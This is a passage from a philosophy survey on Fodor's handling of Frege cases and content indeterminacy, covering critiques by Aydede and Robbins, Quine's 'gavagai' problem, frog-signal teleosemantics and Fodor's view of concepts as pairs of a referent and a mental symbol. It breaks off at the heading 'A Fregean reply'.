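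Even if he were unusual, it would not follow that the laws of psychology do not apply to him. Fodor would need a further premise that they do not cover statistically unusual people, and he does not argue for one. (Fodor told Aydede and Robbins that he had not intended the statistical reading.)

If the principle is instead a norm, stating what an agent has to be like for psychological laws to apply to him at all, then a single failure of equilibrium would exempt Oedipus from all of those laws, including the ones that explain why he eats when he is hungry. Aydede and Robbins point out that Sophocles' audience can follow the story only because Oedipus shares their psychology. Fodor confirmed to them that he had not wanted to exclude a person from psychology because of a few such episodes.

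They therefore limit the norm to particular occasions, so that an agent counts as normal on an occasion only if full information would not change what he does then. On this version, the law about desires and beliefs applies to Oedipus at dinner but not at his wedding, as Fodor wants. But unless Fodor has a further argument for the principle, it excludes Oedipus at his wedding just because he is a Frege patient, which is what Fodor was trying to justify. The three premises have to supply that argument.

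### The gap in the argument

Aydede and Robbins argue that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. To establish the principle, Fodor has to show that if Oedipus is acting normally, then it is true, as he believes, that he would still marry Jocasta if he knew everything. But the second premise implies only that this belief is true if Oedipus acts on it and the marriage succeeds other than by accident.

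So Fodor also needs the claim that the marriage succeeds, and not by accident. The third premise supports the claim that rational actions usually succeed, and not by accident. This implies that a rational action is likely to succeed, but not that this one does. Similarly, even if most trains arrive on time because the railway is well run, we cannot conclude that this morning's train was on time.

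Fodor could close the gap by requiring every rational action to succeed without relying on luck, but psychologists should also be able to explain what people do when their sensible plans fail or when they succeed by luck. The requirement would also beg the question against anyone who thinks that Oedipus acted rationally and failed.

When Aydede and Robbins put this to Fodor, he agreed that he needed something like the missing claim, but said it only had to hold usually, because the principle itself was meant to hold other things being equal. They find it unclear what that qualification could mean here, since the principle was supposed to help determine when other things are equal. If the principle allows exceptions, Fodor also needs to explain why Oedipus is not one of them. If Oedipus were an exception, the law about desires and beliefs would apply to him after all.

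### Choosing what one would not choose with full information

Aydede and Robbins also argue that the first premise is false. Taken literally, it is obviously false, because people can choose things without having any view about what they would prefer if they knew more. Aydede and Robbins therefore treat it as a claim about rational choice. But someone can rationally bet, buy a lottery ticket or vote without having any idea whether she would do the same if she knew everything.

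In a footnote, Fodor had offered a weaker version, in which the strength of your preference should match your confidence that you would keep it if you knew all the facts. If someone offers you a bet on a fair coin, you should not prefer heads to tails, and you should not think it more likely that you would prefer heads if you knew how the coin would land.

Aydede and Robbins reply with a case about sweets. A man with diabetes and a heart condition is late for a meeting and needs sugar at once. He can take an orange sweet or a green one, and has no time to read the labels. He dislikes mint, and he prefers to avoid cholesterol, though a little does not bother him much. He estimates the chances like this:

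| Sweet | Chance of mint | Chance of cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 1% | 95% |
| Green | 50% | 50% |

He strongly prefers the orange sweet, say to degree 0.9. But if he could read the labels, he would look for a sweet with neither mint nor cholesterol, and the green one might qualify. If it has a 0.5 chance of lacking mint and an independent 0.5 chance of lacking cholesterol, the probability that it lacks both is 0.25. So his confidence that he would still choose orange should be nearer to 0.75 than to 0.9.

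In a second version, mint could kill him. He is certain that the orange sweet contains cholesterol and no mint, and he thinks that the green one has a 0.1 chance of containing each. For illustration, suppose that he counts an allergic reaction as a loss of 1,000 and a dose of cholesterol as a loss of 10. His expected losses are:

Orange: 10

Green: (0.1 × 1,000) + (0.1 × 10) = 101

He should take the orange sweet. But if the two chances are again independent, the probability that the green one contains neither ingredient is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So he should think it about 81 per cent likely that he would take the green one if he knew everything. He chooses rationally even though he believes that full information would probably change his choice.

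Pascal's wager has the same structure. Someone may think that God probably does not exist, yet decide to live as a believer because he cannot accept even a small risk of hell. He expects that he would go back to atheism if he knew all the facts. Aydede and Robbins also describe a pregnant woman who was exposed to radiation before genetic screening existed. She ends the pregnancy because of a small risk of serious harm to the baby, though she strongly suspects she would decide otherwise if she knew all the facts.

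Fodor had two replies, which Aydede and Robbins report in their notes. One was that a person may hold the belief about full information only implicitly. He counted her as holding it if she would choose differently on believing that she might not stick to her choice once she knew all the facts. The man in the shop does not hold the belief even implicitly, because he thinks he probably would not stick to his choice and still takes the orange sweet.

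Fodor's other reply was that the cases depend on one outcome being far worse than the others, and that psychologists can idealise away from such cases as physicists idealise away from friction. But a theory of choice is supposed to take the badness of death into account, so it isn't an interference in the way that friction is for a ball rolling down a slope. Aydede and Robbins add a version of the pregnancy case in which the chances are even and the woman's fear of harming the baby is only slightly stronger than her desire for a child.

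These cases also threaten the principle that the premises were meant to support. The man in the shop is probably out of equilibrium, since reading the labels would probably change his choice. If psychological laws did not apply to anyone out of equilibrium, they would probably not apply to him, although his choice is a textbook example of weighing outcomes by their probabilities. The cases do not show anything about Oedipus's own beliefs. He may well have assumed, like most people who get married, that he would make the same choice if he knew everything.

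### Whether Oedipus was rational

Fodor sometimes wrote as if Oedipus's conduct was rash, and so not fully rational. But in his 1989 paper on belief, he had held that Oedipus was not irrational, because he acted on a mental sentence that meant that Jocasta was eligible and contained his symbol for Jocasta, not the one for his mother.

Dennis Arjo's 1996 paper "Sticking Up for Oedipus" defends the earlier judgement. In a passage quoted by Blanco Salgueiro, Arjo says that in practice it is rational to act on the best reasons you have, not on the best reasons there could be. Oedipus had no reason to think that Jocasta was his mother, so his behaviour was reasonable, and Arjo thinks we can easily explain it by his beliefs and desires. He says we might give up on explaining someone's behaviour in that way if they had taken LSD or had a heavy blow to the head.

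On Fodor's behalf, Aydede and Robbins consider defining rationality so that it requires the beliefs behind an action to be true, though they doubt that he intended this. Fodor had said that unless psychologists assume that people generally know the relevant identities, nothing connects the rationality of an action with its likelihood of success. But defining rationality this way would connect them even without that assumption.

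Aydede and Robbins think that rationality, in the ordinary sense, has a simple connection to successful action. Rational people try to have good grounds for their beliefs, and well-grounded beliefs tend to be true, so their actions tend to succeed. This explains why careful people usually get what they want, while allowing for exceptions like Oedipus, who was careful but unlucky. Aydede and Robbins also see no reason why the explanation must come from psychology. Perhaps the creatures psychologists study usually succeed because creatures whose actions usually failed did not survive.

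Arjo's point is a good objection to the idea that Oedipus is beyond psychological explanation, but the exception strategy does not require that idea. Almotahari and Gray, in *Frege Cases and Rationalizing Explanations*, agree with Arjo about Oedipus and point out that he can be an exception to one law and an ordinary instance of another. For example, it may be a law that people propose to those they want to marry if they think the other person wants to marry them, and Oedipus fits that law. Similarly, an albino raven has two wings for the same reason as any other raven. Almotahari and Gray use this point in a later defence of the strategy, on different grounds from Fodor's.

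The faults that Aydede and Robbins find in the three premises show that Fodor has not proved that every psychology must exclude Oedipus. They do not rule out the strategy, since Oedipus might still be an exception for some other reason. Until someone gives that reason, calling him an exception looks like special pleading, as Almotahari and Gray admit. Fodor's modest aim does not remove the problem, since almost any law could be true if we may set aside the cases that seem to refute it.

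### How common Frege cases are

Jerome Wakefield's 2002 objection threatens the strategy more directly. He argued that Frege cases are plentiful and systematically linked to psychological laws, especially in explanations of why people do not do things.

Oedipus shows how much difference this makes. His ignorance mattered twice if we count only the killing and the wedding, but it also mattered on every day of his long marriage to Jocasta, because he would have left her if he had known she was his mother. He stayed because he didn't know. This is an ordinary explanation by what someone believes, and a broad psychology has to treat every occasion for it as an exception.

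Many cases are less dramatic. Someone who wants to talk to a certain novelist may stand behind her in a queue and say nothing because he does not recognise her. He believes that he could talk to the woman in front of him, so on the broad reading of the law he should try. Such failures are common and predictable, because someone who does not know that two of his concepts are of the same thing will tend not to use what he knows under one to get what he wants under the other. They therefore do not look like the accidental exceptions that Fodor could tolerate.

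Aydede and Robbins agree with Fodor that Frege patients are rare and that this is no accident, but they think that people who merely have two unconnected concepts of one thing are very common. The disagreement with Wakefield may therefore depend on what we count. Frege cases are probably rare if only actions that go wrong matter, but they are not rare if we also want to explain why people fail to act. It would be odd for a psychology to explain why Mary went to the refrigerator but not why someone else stayed in his chair.

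A broad psychology can also give the wrong explanation when its prediction is correct. In an example of Blanco Salgueiro's, Juan wants to meet a woman he admires. He hears that a woman who admires him will be at Pedro's party and, being vain, he wants to meet her too. He goes, and she turns out to be the woman he admires. Intuitively, he met his admirer because he planned to, and met the woman he admires by luck. But if his beliefs and desires are only about the woman herself, he wanted to meet her, believed he would meet her at the party, and did, so no luck was involved. Juan behaves as the broad law predicts, so Fodor cannot set his case aside as an exception.

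Fodor could reply that being admired by Juan and admiring Juan are different properties, so the two beliefs differ in broad content. Blanco Salgueiro answers that the example also works with names. Juan might be keen on Roman oratory and go to the party to meet Tully, not knowing that Tully is Cicero, whom he also wants to meet. He adds that this sort of ignorance is the rule in flirting, where people usually don't know when the person they like also likes them.

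According to Brook and Stainton, Fodor held that creatures with beliefs and desires always have mechanisms that limit such ignorance, ensuring that they generally know the facts on which their success depends. They reply that the relevant information must also be available. Oedipus could not have found out who Jocasta was just by being more careful, because he had no access to that information. Fodor did say that the structure of a mental symbol reliably carries information about what caused it, but Brook and Stainton find nothing in the book to guarantee this. They suggest that explaining it might require natural selection, a kind of explanation Fodor disliked. The exception strategy might require only that people usually know the relevant identities, whatever the reason. But Fodor had wanted to explain why content and symbols stay correlated, as the police explain why most dollar bills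 are real.

Aydede and Robbins conclude that a narrow psychology is better because it covers Oedipus as well as everyone else, but they add in a note that this advantage depends on there being a workable kind of narrow content. Fodor had long argued that inferential role could not provide one. If he was right, they say, we may have to accept that psychological laws about content cannot explain why Frege patients do what they do.

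They doubt that things are so bad, because people explain Frege cases successfully all the time, including ones that involve several people. Fodor could explain these cases differently. Oedipus had two mental symbols for Jocasta, and a psychologist could explain his behaviour by the symbols' different forms, without appealing to any law about content.

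## 1994–2018: Telling apart properties that always occur together

In a Frege case, two mental symbols carry the same information because they are about the same thing. The converse difficulty arises when two properties always occur together. A single symbol then carries information about both, and an informational theory has to explain why the symbol means one and not the other. Mariano treats the two difficulties as halves of a double disjunction problem.

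The best-known example comes from W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist finds that speakers of an unfamiliar language assent to "gavagai" when and only when a rabbit is present, and naturally translates it as "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and feet still attached to a rabbit, and a momentary stage in a rabbit's life. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of these translations is correct.

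In *The price of information*, Gates (1996) used this example against informational theories of thought. Let R be the mental symbol that ought to mean *rabbit*. If there is a law that rabbits cause R, there is also a law that undetached rabbit parts cause it. Asymmetric dependence does not seem to help, because we would have to suppose that rabbits stopped causing R while their undetached parts still did, or the reverse, and it is hard to see what that would involve.

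Fodor had treated Frege cases as rare exceptions to psychological laws. He could not treat the co-occurrence of rabbits and rabbit parts as a rare exception, because every rabbit has parts.

### Two properties, or two concepts of one property

Properties are coextensive if exactly the same things have them. *Rabbit* and *undetached rabbit part* are not strictly coextensive, because a rabbit is more than any of its parts and so nothing is both. But neither property ever occurs without the other, which is enough to cause the trouble. Other pairs differ in how tight the connection is, and in some there is only one property:

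| Pair | Properties | Could one occur without the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical and plastic, where all spheres happen to be plastic | Two | Yes, in a wooden sphere |
| Fly and small dark moving thing, in a certain pond | Two | Yes, in another pond |
| Rabbit and undetached rabbit part | Two | No |
| Water and H2O | One | No, since water is H2O |
| Being Hesperus and being Phosphorus | One | No, since both are being Venus |

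When two distinct properties always occur together, a theory of content has to specify which one a symbol refers to. If a symbol R means *undetached rabbit part*, someone who applies R to a whole rabbit is making a mistake. Being water and being H2O are the same property, so a symbol that refers to one refers to the other. The theory still has to explain how a person can have two concepts of that property, which is Frege's puzzle.

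Philosophers disagree about how finely to divide properties, so it is sometimes unclear whether a pair is really two properties or one. For example, any closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, but having three sides and having three angles could count as one property or two.

Dretske's definition of content gives a strange result when two properties always occur together. He defines a state's content as the most specific information it carries, so the content cannot be nested in any other information that the state carries. As Cohen observes in *Information and Content*, the information that there is a rabbit and the information that there are undetached rabbit parts are nested in each other. Dretske was prepared to say that a signal cannot have one of two such contents without the other, but his definition implies that it can have neither. Cohen leaves open the possibility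 that the content is the disjunction, *rabbit or undetached rabbit part*. This seems too generous, because the definition also excludes the disjunction, which is nested in each of its halves.

The problem does not arise for water and H2O. If they are the same property, the information that something is water is the information that it is H2O, and it is not nested in any other information of that kind. Dretske's definition can therefore give a symbol for water a content, but it gives a symbol for H2O the same content.

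Appealing to normal conditions does not distinguish rabbits from their parts either. In good light at close range we can tell rabbits from hares, but a rabbit's parts are still present whenever the rabbit is. As Cohen points out, if two properties must occur together, a symbol that covaries with one covaries with the other in every possible condition.

### Concepts with different parts

In 1981 Dretske answered the problem about water and H2O by arguing that two concepts can carry the same information and still be different concepts, because they differ in structure. The concept H2O is complex because it is built from the concepts of hydrogen and oxygen, among others, while the concept WATER may be simple. Someone could therefore have the concept WATER without the concept HYDROGEN, as most people did before chemistry, but nobody could have the concept H2O without it.

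This answer works well for water and H2O, because it explains how a person can believe that there is water in the glass without believing that there is H2O in it, and why learning that water is H2O requires learning some chemistry. It also separates the concept UNDETACHED RABBIT PART from the concept RABBIT, because the first contains the second along with a concept of a part.

But it does not settle what the simple symbol R means, because R has no parts and carries information about both rabbits and undetached rabbit parts. We express "undetached rabbit part" with a complex phrase, but nothing in the definition of information prevents a simple symbol from meaning the same thing. Dretske could add a rule that simple symbols refer only to certain kinds of property, but he would have to say which kinds, and why.

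The answer also fails when both concepts are simple. Someone who learned the words "gorse" and "furze" from different people may have two simple concepts of one shrub, and neither is built from anything the other lacks. If Kripke was right about names, the astronomer's two concepts of Venus are simple too. This limit matters more for Fodor than for most philosophers, because he held that nearly every concept we express with a single word is simple.

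### Fodor's test

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor proposed to find out what R means from how a thinker combines it with other symbols. In a comment on Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Daniel Weiskopf says that Fodor was responding to Gates's dissertation. Fodor's example was triangles and their parts, but Brook and Stainton explain the test with rabbits.

Suppose that a rabbit is facing the thinker. She has the symbol R and another symbol, F, that ought to mean *front half of a rabbit*. Compare two interpretations:

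- R means *rabbit* and F means *front half of a rabbit*. Nothing is both, so she should never accept "That is R and F".
- R means *undetached rabbit part* and F means *undetached part of the front half of a rabbit*. The rabbit's nose is both, so she should sometimes accept "That is R and F".

If she always refuses the conjunction, R means *rabbit*. The test also works if we reinterpret only R. If R means *undetached rabbit part* and F keeps its ordinary meaning, she should accept the conjunction as true of the front half itself, because it is an undetached part of the rabbit.

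The word "same" offers a similar test. We point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this R is the same as that one. Someone who means *rabbit* will say yes, while someone who means *undetached rabbit part* will say no, because an ear is not a foot. But Quine had anticipated this test. The word we translate as "same" might mean *belongs to the same rabbit as*, and then the answer is yes on either interpretation. So we can't use the test unless we already know what her word for "same" means.

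The test with "and" has a related problem. It assumes that "that" picks out a single thing in "That is R and F", which is part of what we were trying to find out. If she takes "that" to be the rabbit when she thinks of R and the front half when she thinks of F, she can accept "That is R" and "That is F" separately and still refuse to combine them.

Ray (1997), in *Fodor and the Inscrutability Problem*, used three counterexamples to argue that Fodor's proposal cannot succeed. Wakefield (2003), in *Fodor on Inscrutability*, replied that the proposal survives the objections from Ray and Gates if we apply it primarily to mental symbols. He still thought it failed, partly on the grounds that Fodor had no right to assume that all of a thinker's predicates apply to the same category of thing.

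An example shows why this assumption matters. If R means *undetached rabbit part* and F means *momentary stage of the front half of a rabbit*, then nothing is both R and F, because a part such as an ear or a nose lasts for years. She should always refuse the conjunction, as she would if R meant *rabbit*, so her refusals do not show that R means *rabbit*. Testing R and F with more symbols may not help. She will accept that some things are R and white, and that some are F and white, but her symbol for white could apply both to white parts and to white stages.

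A defender could point out that surely no sensible person would mix parts and stages like this. But an informational theory has to explain why using facts about information, and the information that F carries about front halves is also information about their stages.

### Whether information is still enough

Even a successful test would have raised a problem for Fodor, because it would have relied on inferences, and he had long denied that content depends on them. He and Ernest Lepore had written a paper called *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*.

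If a thinker's inferences help to make R mean *rabbit*, content does not depend on information alone. The information that R carries narrows the candidates to rabbits, their parts, their stages and so on, and the inferences determine which of these R means. Wakefield describes the proposal as a combination of informational and inferential elements. Fodor could have said instead that the inferences are only evidence of what R means, but then something else would have to make R mean *rabbit*, and the information that R carries cannot do so.

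Fodor argued that the combination was harmless because it used only the logic of "and". Someone can reject inferential role as a general theory and still accept that the meaning of "and" depends on inferences. But Brook and Stainton doubt that he could keep this logic separate from everything else a person believes. Someone may reject "That is a rabbit and the Queen's pet" because of what she knows about the Queen, whereas she rejects "That is a rabbit and the front half of a rabbit" because of what the words mean. Fodor's test should count only the second kind of rejection, but in arguing against inferential role, he had denied that there is a principled way to distinguish the two.

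Brook and Stainton also ask why these refusals should match the world. A brain's never joining R and F with its symbol for "and" is a fact about how it handles uninterpreted symbols, and does not guarantee that nothing is both R and F. Fodor could define incompatibility as the thinker's unwillingness to join the two symbols, but they call this desperate. Although he had explained why Frege cases should be uncommon exceptions, he did not explain why symbols and contents should match here.

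They think a purely informational answer is possible if information includes more than covariation. Rabbits and their parts have different causal powers, so they are causally connected to R in different ways. If the causal powers of rabbits maintain the connection between R and the presence of rabbits, R means *rabbit*, and inference isn't needed to determine its meaning.

This proposal may favour the wrong property. When a rabbit faces someone in daylight, the light that reaches her comes from the parts of its surface turned towards her. Those parts cause R more directly than the whole animal does, and the rabbit's back legs may play no role. One could reply that the whole rabbit matters because it explains why similar parts keep turning up together, but then the answer depends on what gives the best explanation, not just on what causes R. According to Gates, every attempt to repair an informational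 theory in response to Quine takes it further from its original aim of explaining content in physical terms.

### What the frog's signal is for

Many philosophers who found information insufficient added biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped blood, so pumping is their function. In a simple version of the theory stated by Cohen, a signal has the function of carrying the information that *p* if earlier signals of that type increased the fitness of the animal's ancestors by carrying it. The signal's content is the information it has the function of carrying. A signal can fail to perform its function, as a heart can fail to pump, so it can be false.

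In the standard example, cells in a frog's visual system respond when something small and dark moves past, and the frog snaps at it. In a pond where all such things are flies, and all flies are food for frogs, these cells carry information about small dark things, flies and food. Unlike rabbits and their parts, these can occur without one another. A frog will snap at a lead pellet rolled in front of it, and it will ignore dead flies because they do not move.

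Cohen gives the usual objection to the simple version. In the ancestral pond, a frog would have swallowed the same objects whether it was snapping at flies, at food or at small dark moving things. The effect on fitness is the same under each description, so fitness alone does not determine what the signal means. Later theories add different rules for choosing a description.

Ruth Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the signal. The frog's signal guides its tongue, and the tongue's movement helped the frog's ancestors only when it brought food to the stomach. For Millikan, the signal's content is the condition that must hold for these mechanisms to do their job in the way that explains why selection favoured them. The frog's signal therefore means something like *frog food here*. The content doesn't include the object's colour or its being a fly, because a pale insect or a nutritious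 beetle would have fed the frog just as well if the tongue had caught it.

Karen Neander looks instead at the mechanism that produces the signal. She argues that its function is to respond to the features it can detect, so the signal means *small dark moving thing*. This fits the way biologists study such animals. Toads will hunt a strip of cardboard if it moves lengthwise, as a worm does, but lose interest if it moves broadside. Biologists explain this by describing how the toad's brain processes size, shape and motion, without mentioning nutrition. In Neander's view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. The mechanism can still misrepresent things if it breaks down, as it does in toads with certain brain injuries, which try to catch things much too large to eat.

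In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea starts from a task that a system performs reliably because evolution or learning has favoured the result. For the frog, the task is getting food. Several correlations may help explain its success, and Shea chooses the one that explains it without relying on a further correlation. The correlation between the signal and small dark things explains how the frog gets fed only because small dark things in the pond tend to be food. The correlation between the signal and food explains this without that further fact, so his rule favours a content like *something nutritious there*.

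| Theorist | What the frog's signal means | Is it false when a pellet causes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Small dark moving thing | No |
| Shea | Something nutritious | Yes |

None of these rules yields the content *fly*, although philosophers often say casually that the frog sees a fly. The fly's place in insect taxonomy does not explain how the frog detects it or why eating it is useful.

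Kenneth Aizawa argues for Neander's kind of answer in the comments on Gualtiero's post. The frog may get flies by representing moving black dots, which is useful because the dots are so often flies. Similarly, colour vision may have helped primates find fruit by representing red, roundish things. The fact that detecting something was useful does not show that the animal represented the property that made it useful.

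A full explanation of why the frog survives mentions both that it snaps at small dark things and that it gets food by doing so. Function rules out some candidates for the content of its signal, such as *fly*, but choosing between *food* and *small dark thing* also requires a rule about which part of the explanation matters. Neander's rule seems better for describing how the frog's eyes work, and Millikan's and Shea's for explaining why the frog has such a signal at all. It is not obvious that the content must be *food* rather than *small dark thing*, or the reverse.

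Making content depend on history also creates a problem. In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of him. This Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on a strictly historical account of function his brain states have no functions and he has no thoughts. Brook and Stainton say that, intuitively, he has contentful states from the start. Fodor's theory gives the same result, because it makes content depend on what would cause his symbols, not on what has caused them. On Shea's theory, unlike one based on evolution alone, the Swampman could acquire functions once the results of his actions began to shape what he did.

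### Two concepts with one function

Function can choose between food and small dark things because there are two properties, and one may explain something that the other does not. It cannot distinguish WATER from H2O in the same way:

1. A state has the function of detecting a property if detecting that property explains why evolution or learning preserved states of that type.
2. Water is H2O.
3. So whatever an animal gained by detecting water, it gained by detecting H2O.
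4. So a state that has the function of detecting water has the function of detecting H2O.

It seems more natural to say that our ancestors survived because they could find water than because they could find H2O, but this difference lies in how we think about what they drank. If a theory used this difference to distinguish two contents, it would be explaining the content of one set of thoughts by the content of another.

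An animal might find the same prey by sight during the day and by smell at night, using a different signal for each and never connecting the two. Each signal evolved because it led such animals to that prey, so on Millikan's theory both have the same content, even though they have different triggers and one guides a chase and the other an ambush. The astronomer did not inherit his two symbols for Venus, but if he acquired both by learning to keep track of that planet, a theory that appeals to learning likewise gives them the same referent.

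One could therefore reasonably say that the two signals have the same content but different functions. However, this places the difference outside what the signals refer to, as Dretske did when he distinguished WATER from H2O by structure.

### Egan's objection

In her comment on Gualtiero's post, Frances Egan raised the general objection that none of the existing naturalistic accounts, informational or function-based, can pick out the "fine-grained, determinate content" that we assume mental representation requires. The relations between mental states and cows also hold between those states and undetached cow parts or stages of cows. She noted that the point was not original, and doubted that minor changes to any of the theories would solve the problem.

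Weiskopf agreed with her. He thinks progress requires assuming in advance that some properties are fit to be represented and others are not, which is arguably not naturalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a similar view of causal theories in general. Philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that fix content from the rest, and their attempts repeatedly risk tacitly relying on meaning.

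Dan Ryder was willing to make an assumption of the kind Weiskopf described. Our visual system has a mechanism for tracking moving objects. It also carries information about their parts, but Ryder says that evolution selected it for tracking objects, because the most natural causal explanation of its success involves objects and not undetached parts. In the same way, he says, protons attract electrons, and undetached parts of protons do not. (The proton is a poor example, because physicists attribute its charge to the quarks inside it.) If a critic answers that no explanation is more natural than any other, Ryder thinks that the critic has given up on an objective world for thoughts to be about, and that a theory of content should not have to settle that dispute.

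This seems a fair reply to someone who demands that a theory of content assume nothing about the world. Biologists and physicists also treat some ways of classifying things as better than others, and a naturalist may follow them. But Ryder still has to show that the better explanation always involves the property we believe we are thinking about, and in the frog case there were two good explanations.

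Eric Thomson hoped that experiments could tell these properties apart where definitions had failed. People with a disorder called simultanagnosia see only one object at a time, which gives researchers some evidence of what the visual system treats as one object. Researchers could show people films of rabbit parts coming together and pulling apart, and check whether the brain assigns one marker or several. If it assigns one marker to a whole rabbit, that is some evidence that it represents the rabbit rather than its many parts. But counting does not rule out every alternative, because at any moment there is also exactly one current stage of the rabbit. Josh Weisberg objected that Quine's alternatives are finer than anything vision distinguishes. Thomson admitted he was not sure his proposal solved the problem, but he did not think this was a reason to give up on information.

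Another reply is that a theory of content may not need to tell these properties apart. Weisberg suggested that there may be no content in the strict sense, only a vague and context-dependent way of describing people that helps us predict what they do. Thomson similarly wondered whether the differences between Quine's alternatives matter for perception, since nobody could tell if we exchanged an experience of a rabbit for an experience of its undetached parts.

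A biologist can explain the frog's snapping without such precision, by describing what triggers the signal and what the frog gains by it. The precision matters more with people, because their beliefs are supposed to be true or false. If someone looks at a rabbit and thinks that it weighs two kilograms, her thought may well be true if it is about the rabbit, but it is false if it is about the rabbit's ear.

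## 1998–2015: Two mental symbols for one thing

Biological function cannot separate Hesperus from Phosphorus, even if it can separate flies from food, because Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet. In *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998), Fodor accepted that the astronomer's two concepts have exactly the same content, but said they are still two concepts because they involve two mental symbols. He had taken a similar view of beliefs in 1989, and *Concepts* made it part of a general account of what concepts are.

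In a review essay on the book, Stainton and Viger (2000) state the account by treating a concept as an ordered pair:

(R, M)

R is what the concept refers to, and M is a mode of presentation, Fodor's term for whatever distinguishes two concepts of the same thing. He argued that M is a mental symbol. The astronomer has the concepts (Venus, H) and (Venus, P), where H and P are again his symbols for the evening and the morning planet. Only the first member of each pair is content. Fodor accepted the awkward consequence that the concepts WATER and H2O mean the same thing.

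With these pairs, Fodor could describe both the astronomer's case and Twin Earth without narrow content. The astronomer's two concepts have the same referent and differ only in the symbol. Oscar and Twin Oscar share a symbol, W, but Oscar's concept is (H2O, W) and Twin Oscar's is (XYZ, W), so their concepts differ only in the referent.

General concepts can also come in such pairs. *Lessons in Mentalese* (Times Higher Education, 1998) gives an example in which Lois Lane believes that Superman adores groundhogs and that Clark Kent loathes woodchucks. Superman is Clark Kent and groundhogs are woodchucks, so she has two concepts of one man and two of one kind of animal.

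### What a difference in form can do

Suppose that the astronomer's beliefs are sentences in his memory, and that his reasoning follows this rule:

From "x is F" and "x is G", derive "x is F and G", provided that the same symbol fills both x places.

The rule depends only on the form of the symbols, so nothing in the astronomer's mind has to check what they refer to. If his memory contains "H is bright" and "H is a planet", he derives "H is bright and a planet" because the symbols match. He derives nothing from "H is bright" and "P is a planet" because H and P do not match, although both sentences are about Venus.

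Now suppose that he compares his records and stores the sentence "H = P". This lets him use another rule, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls identity elimination. From an identity and a sentence containing one of its terms, one may derive the same sentence with the other term put in. His reasoning can then go as follows:

1. H is bright. (stored)
2. P is a planet. (stored)
3. H = P. (stored)
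4. P is bright. (from 1 and 3)
5. P is bright and a planet. (from 4 and 2)

Storing "H = H" would not have helped, because the astronomer could only have used identity elimination to derive "H is bright" again. Yet on Fodor's view, "H = H" and "H = P" have the same content. Accepting an identity can therefore change what someone can work out without giving him new information about the world. This explains why the discovery mattered to the astronomer's thinking, but it may not satisfy someone who thinks the astronomer learned a new fact by accepting the identity itself, and not just by making the observations that led to it.

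The same mechanism explains why Lex Luthor does not hide. He has stored a sentence that means *if Superman is nearby, hide*, and when he notices Clark he stores one that means *Clark is nearby*. The second sentence does not match the first part of the conditional, so he has no reason to draw the conclusion and makes no logical mistake.

But if the form of Luthor's symbols explains why he stays where he is, it presumably also explains why he hides on other days, and then it is unclear what is left for content to explain. Jacob argues that Fodor's theory deprives content of the causal role it was supposed to have in psychology. Fodor held that psychological laws are stated in terms of content, and that computations on symbols are the mechanism that makes the laws hold. Content would still be useful for describing what Luthor has in common with other people who hide from Superman, whatever symbols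 they use. But this use depends on the laws being mostly right, and Frege cases were supposed to show that they are not.

### Why Fodor did not put the difference into content

Fodor rejected the simpler view that H and P differ in content because the astronomer draws different inferences with them. He already had his objection from holism, and in *Concepts* he added the worry that this view would make his theory circular. He explained inference as a kind of computation, and computation as a causal process that respects the content of symbols, so he could not then use inference to explain content.

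Molder (1999), in *Informational Atomism versus Inferential Role Semantics in Jerry Fodor's Concepts*, discusses a further objection, which Fodor and Lepore had made in 1991. The content of the concept MEWING CAT depends only on the contents of MEWING and CAT and how they combine. But someone who believes that mewing cats are hungry may infer that something is hungry from its being a mewing cat, though she would not infer this from its being a cat or from its mewing. The inferences she draws with the whole concept therefore do not depend only on those she draws with its parts, so they cannot be its content. Molder replies that a theory need not count all of these inferences as part of a concept's content. Christopher Peacocke's theory counts only certain basic judgements that someone must be able to make to have a concept, and it derives the conditions for having a complex concept from those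 for having its parts.

Molder also argues that Fodor's account leaves out the cognitive significance of concepts. The complaint has some merit, although H and P do affect what the astronomer can infer. If he had used P for the evening planet and H for the morning one from the start, his thinking would have been the same. H is his concept of an *evening* planet because of what triggers it and which sentences contain it. Fodor treats these facts as part of the astronomer's beliefs and abilities, not part of the concept. Someone who thinks Frege's puzzle is about how Venus seems to the astronomer may feel that Fodor counts the astronomer's concepts without saying what they are like.

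### Grasping a sense in only one way

Fodor had not yet shown that modes of presentation must be symbols. Frege's senses were meant to do the same job, and Frege took them to be abstract and outside the mind. In *Concepts*, Fodor argued that nothing outside the mind could do it:

1. There are many ways of thinking about Venus, which is why reference alone cannot distinguish concepts of it.
2. If senses are to distinguish these concepts, each sense must provide exactly one way of thinking about Venus.
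3. If someone could grasp the same sense in two ways, it would provide two ways of thinking about Venus.
4. So there must be only one way to grasp each sense.
5. Nothing about an abstract object guarantees this.

Fodor compared a sense to a diagram of a triangle. Someone doing geometry can use the same diagram to think about triangles, equilateral triangles or closed figures in general, so what she is thinking about depends partly on how she uses it. Frege has to say that nobody could use a sense in more than one way, and Fodor thought Frege could support this only by "sheer stipulation".

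Fodor reported a reply from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. Nobody worries that the only way for a thing to have the property of being red is to be red, so Sosa asked why it should be more worrying that there is only one way to grasp a sense. Fodor answered that the claim about redness is a truism, whereas "mode of presentation" is a technical term, and anyone who uses it has to explain how a mode of presentation could affect what a person thinks. He compared Frege's view to using the arithmetical difference between 3 and 4 to explain the psychological difference between thinking about 3 and thinking about 4.

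According to Fodor, mental symbols do not have this problem, because they are in the head and can have effects there, so we can count them by their effects. If someone seems to use one symbol in two ways, with different effects on her thinking, she has two symbols.

This gives Fodor what he accuses Frege of lacking, but only if he concedes that a symbol's effects help to determine which symbol it is. In the astronomer's computation, H and P differed in form. If form is just shape, a mental symbol is like the diagram, and nothing prevents a brain from using one shape in two ways.

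### A Fregean reply

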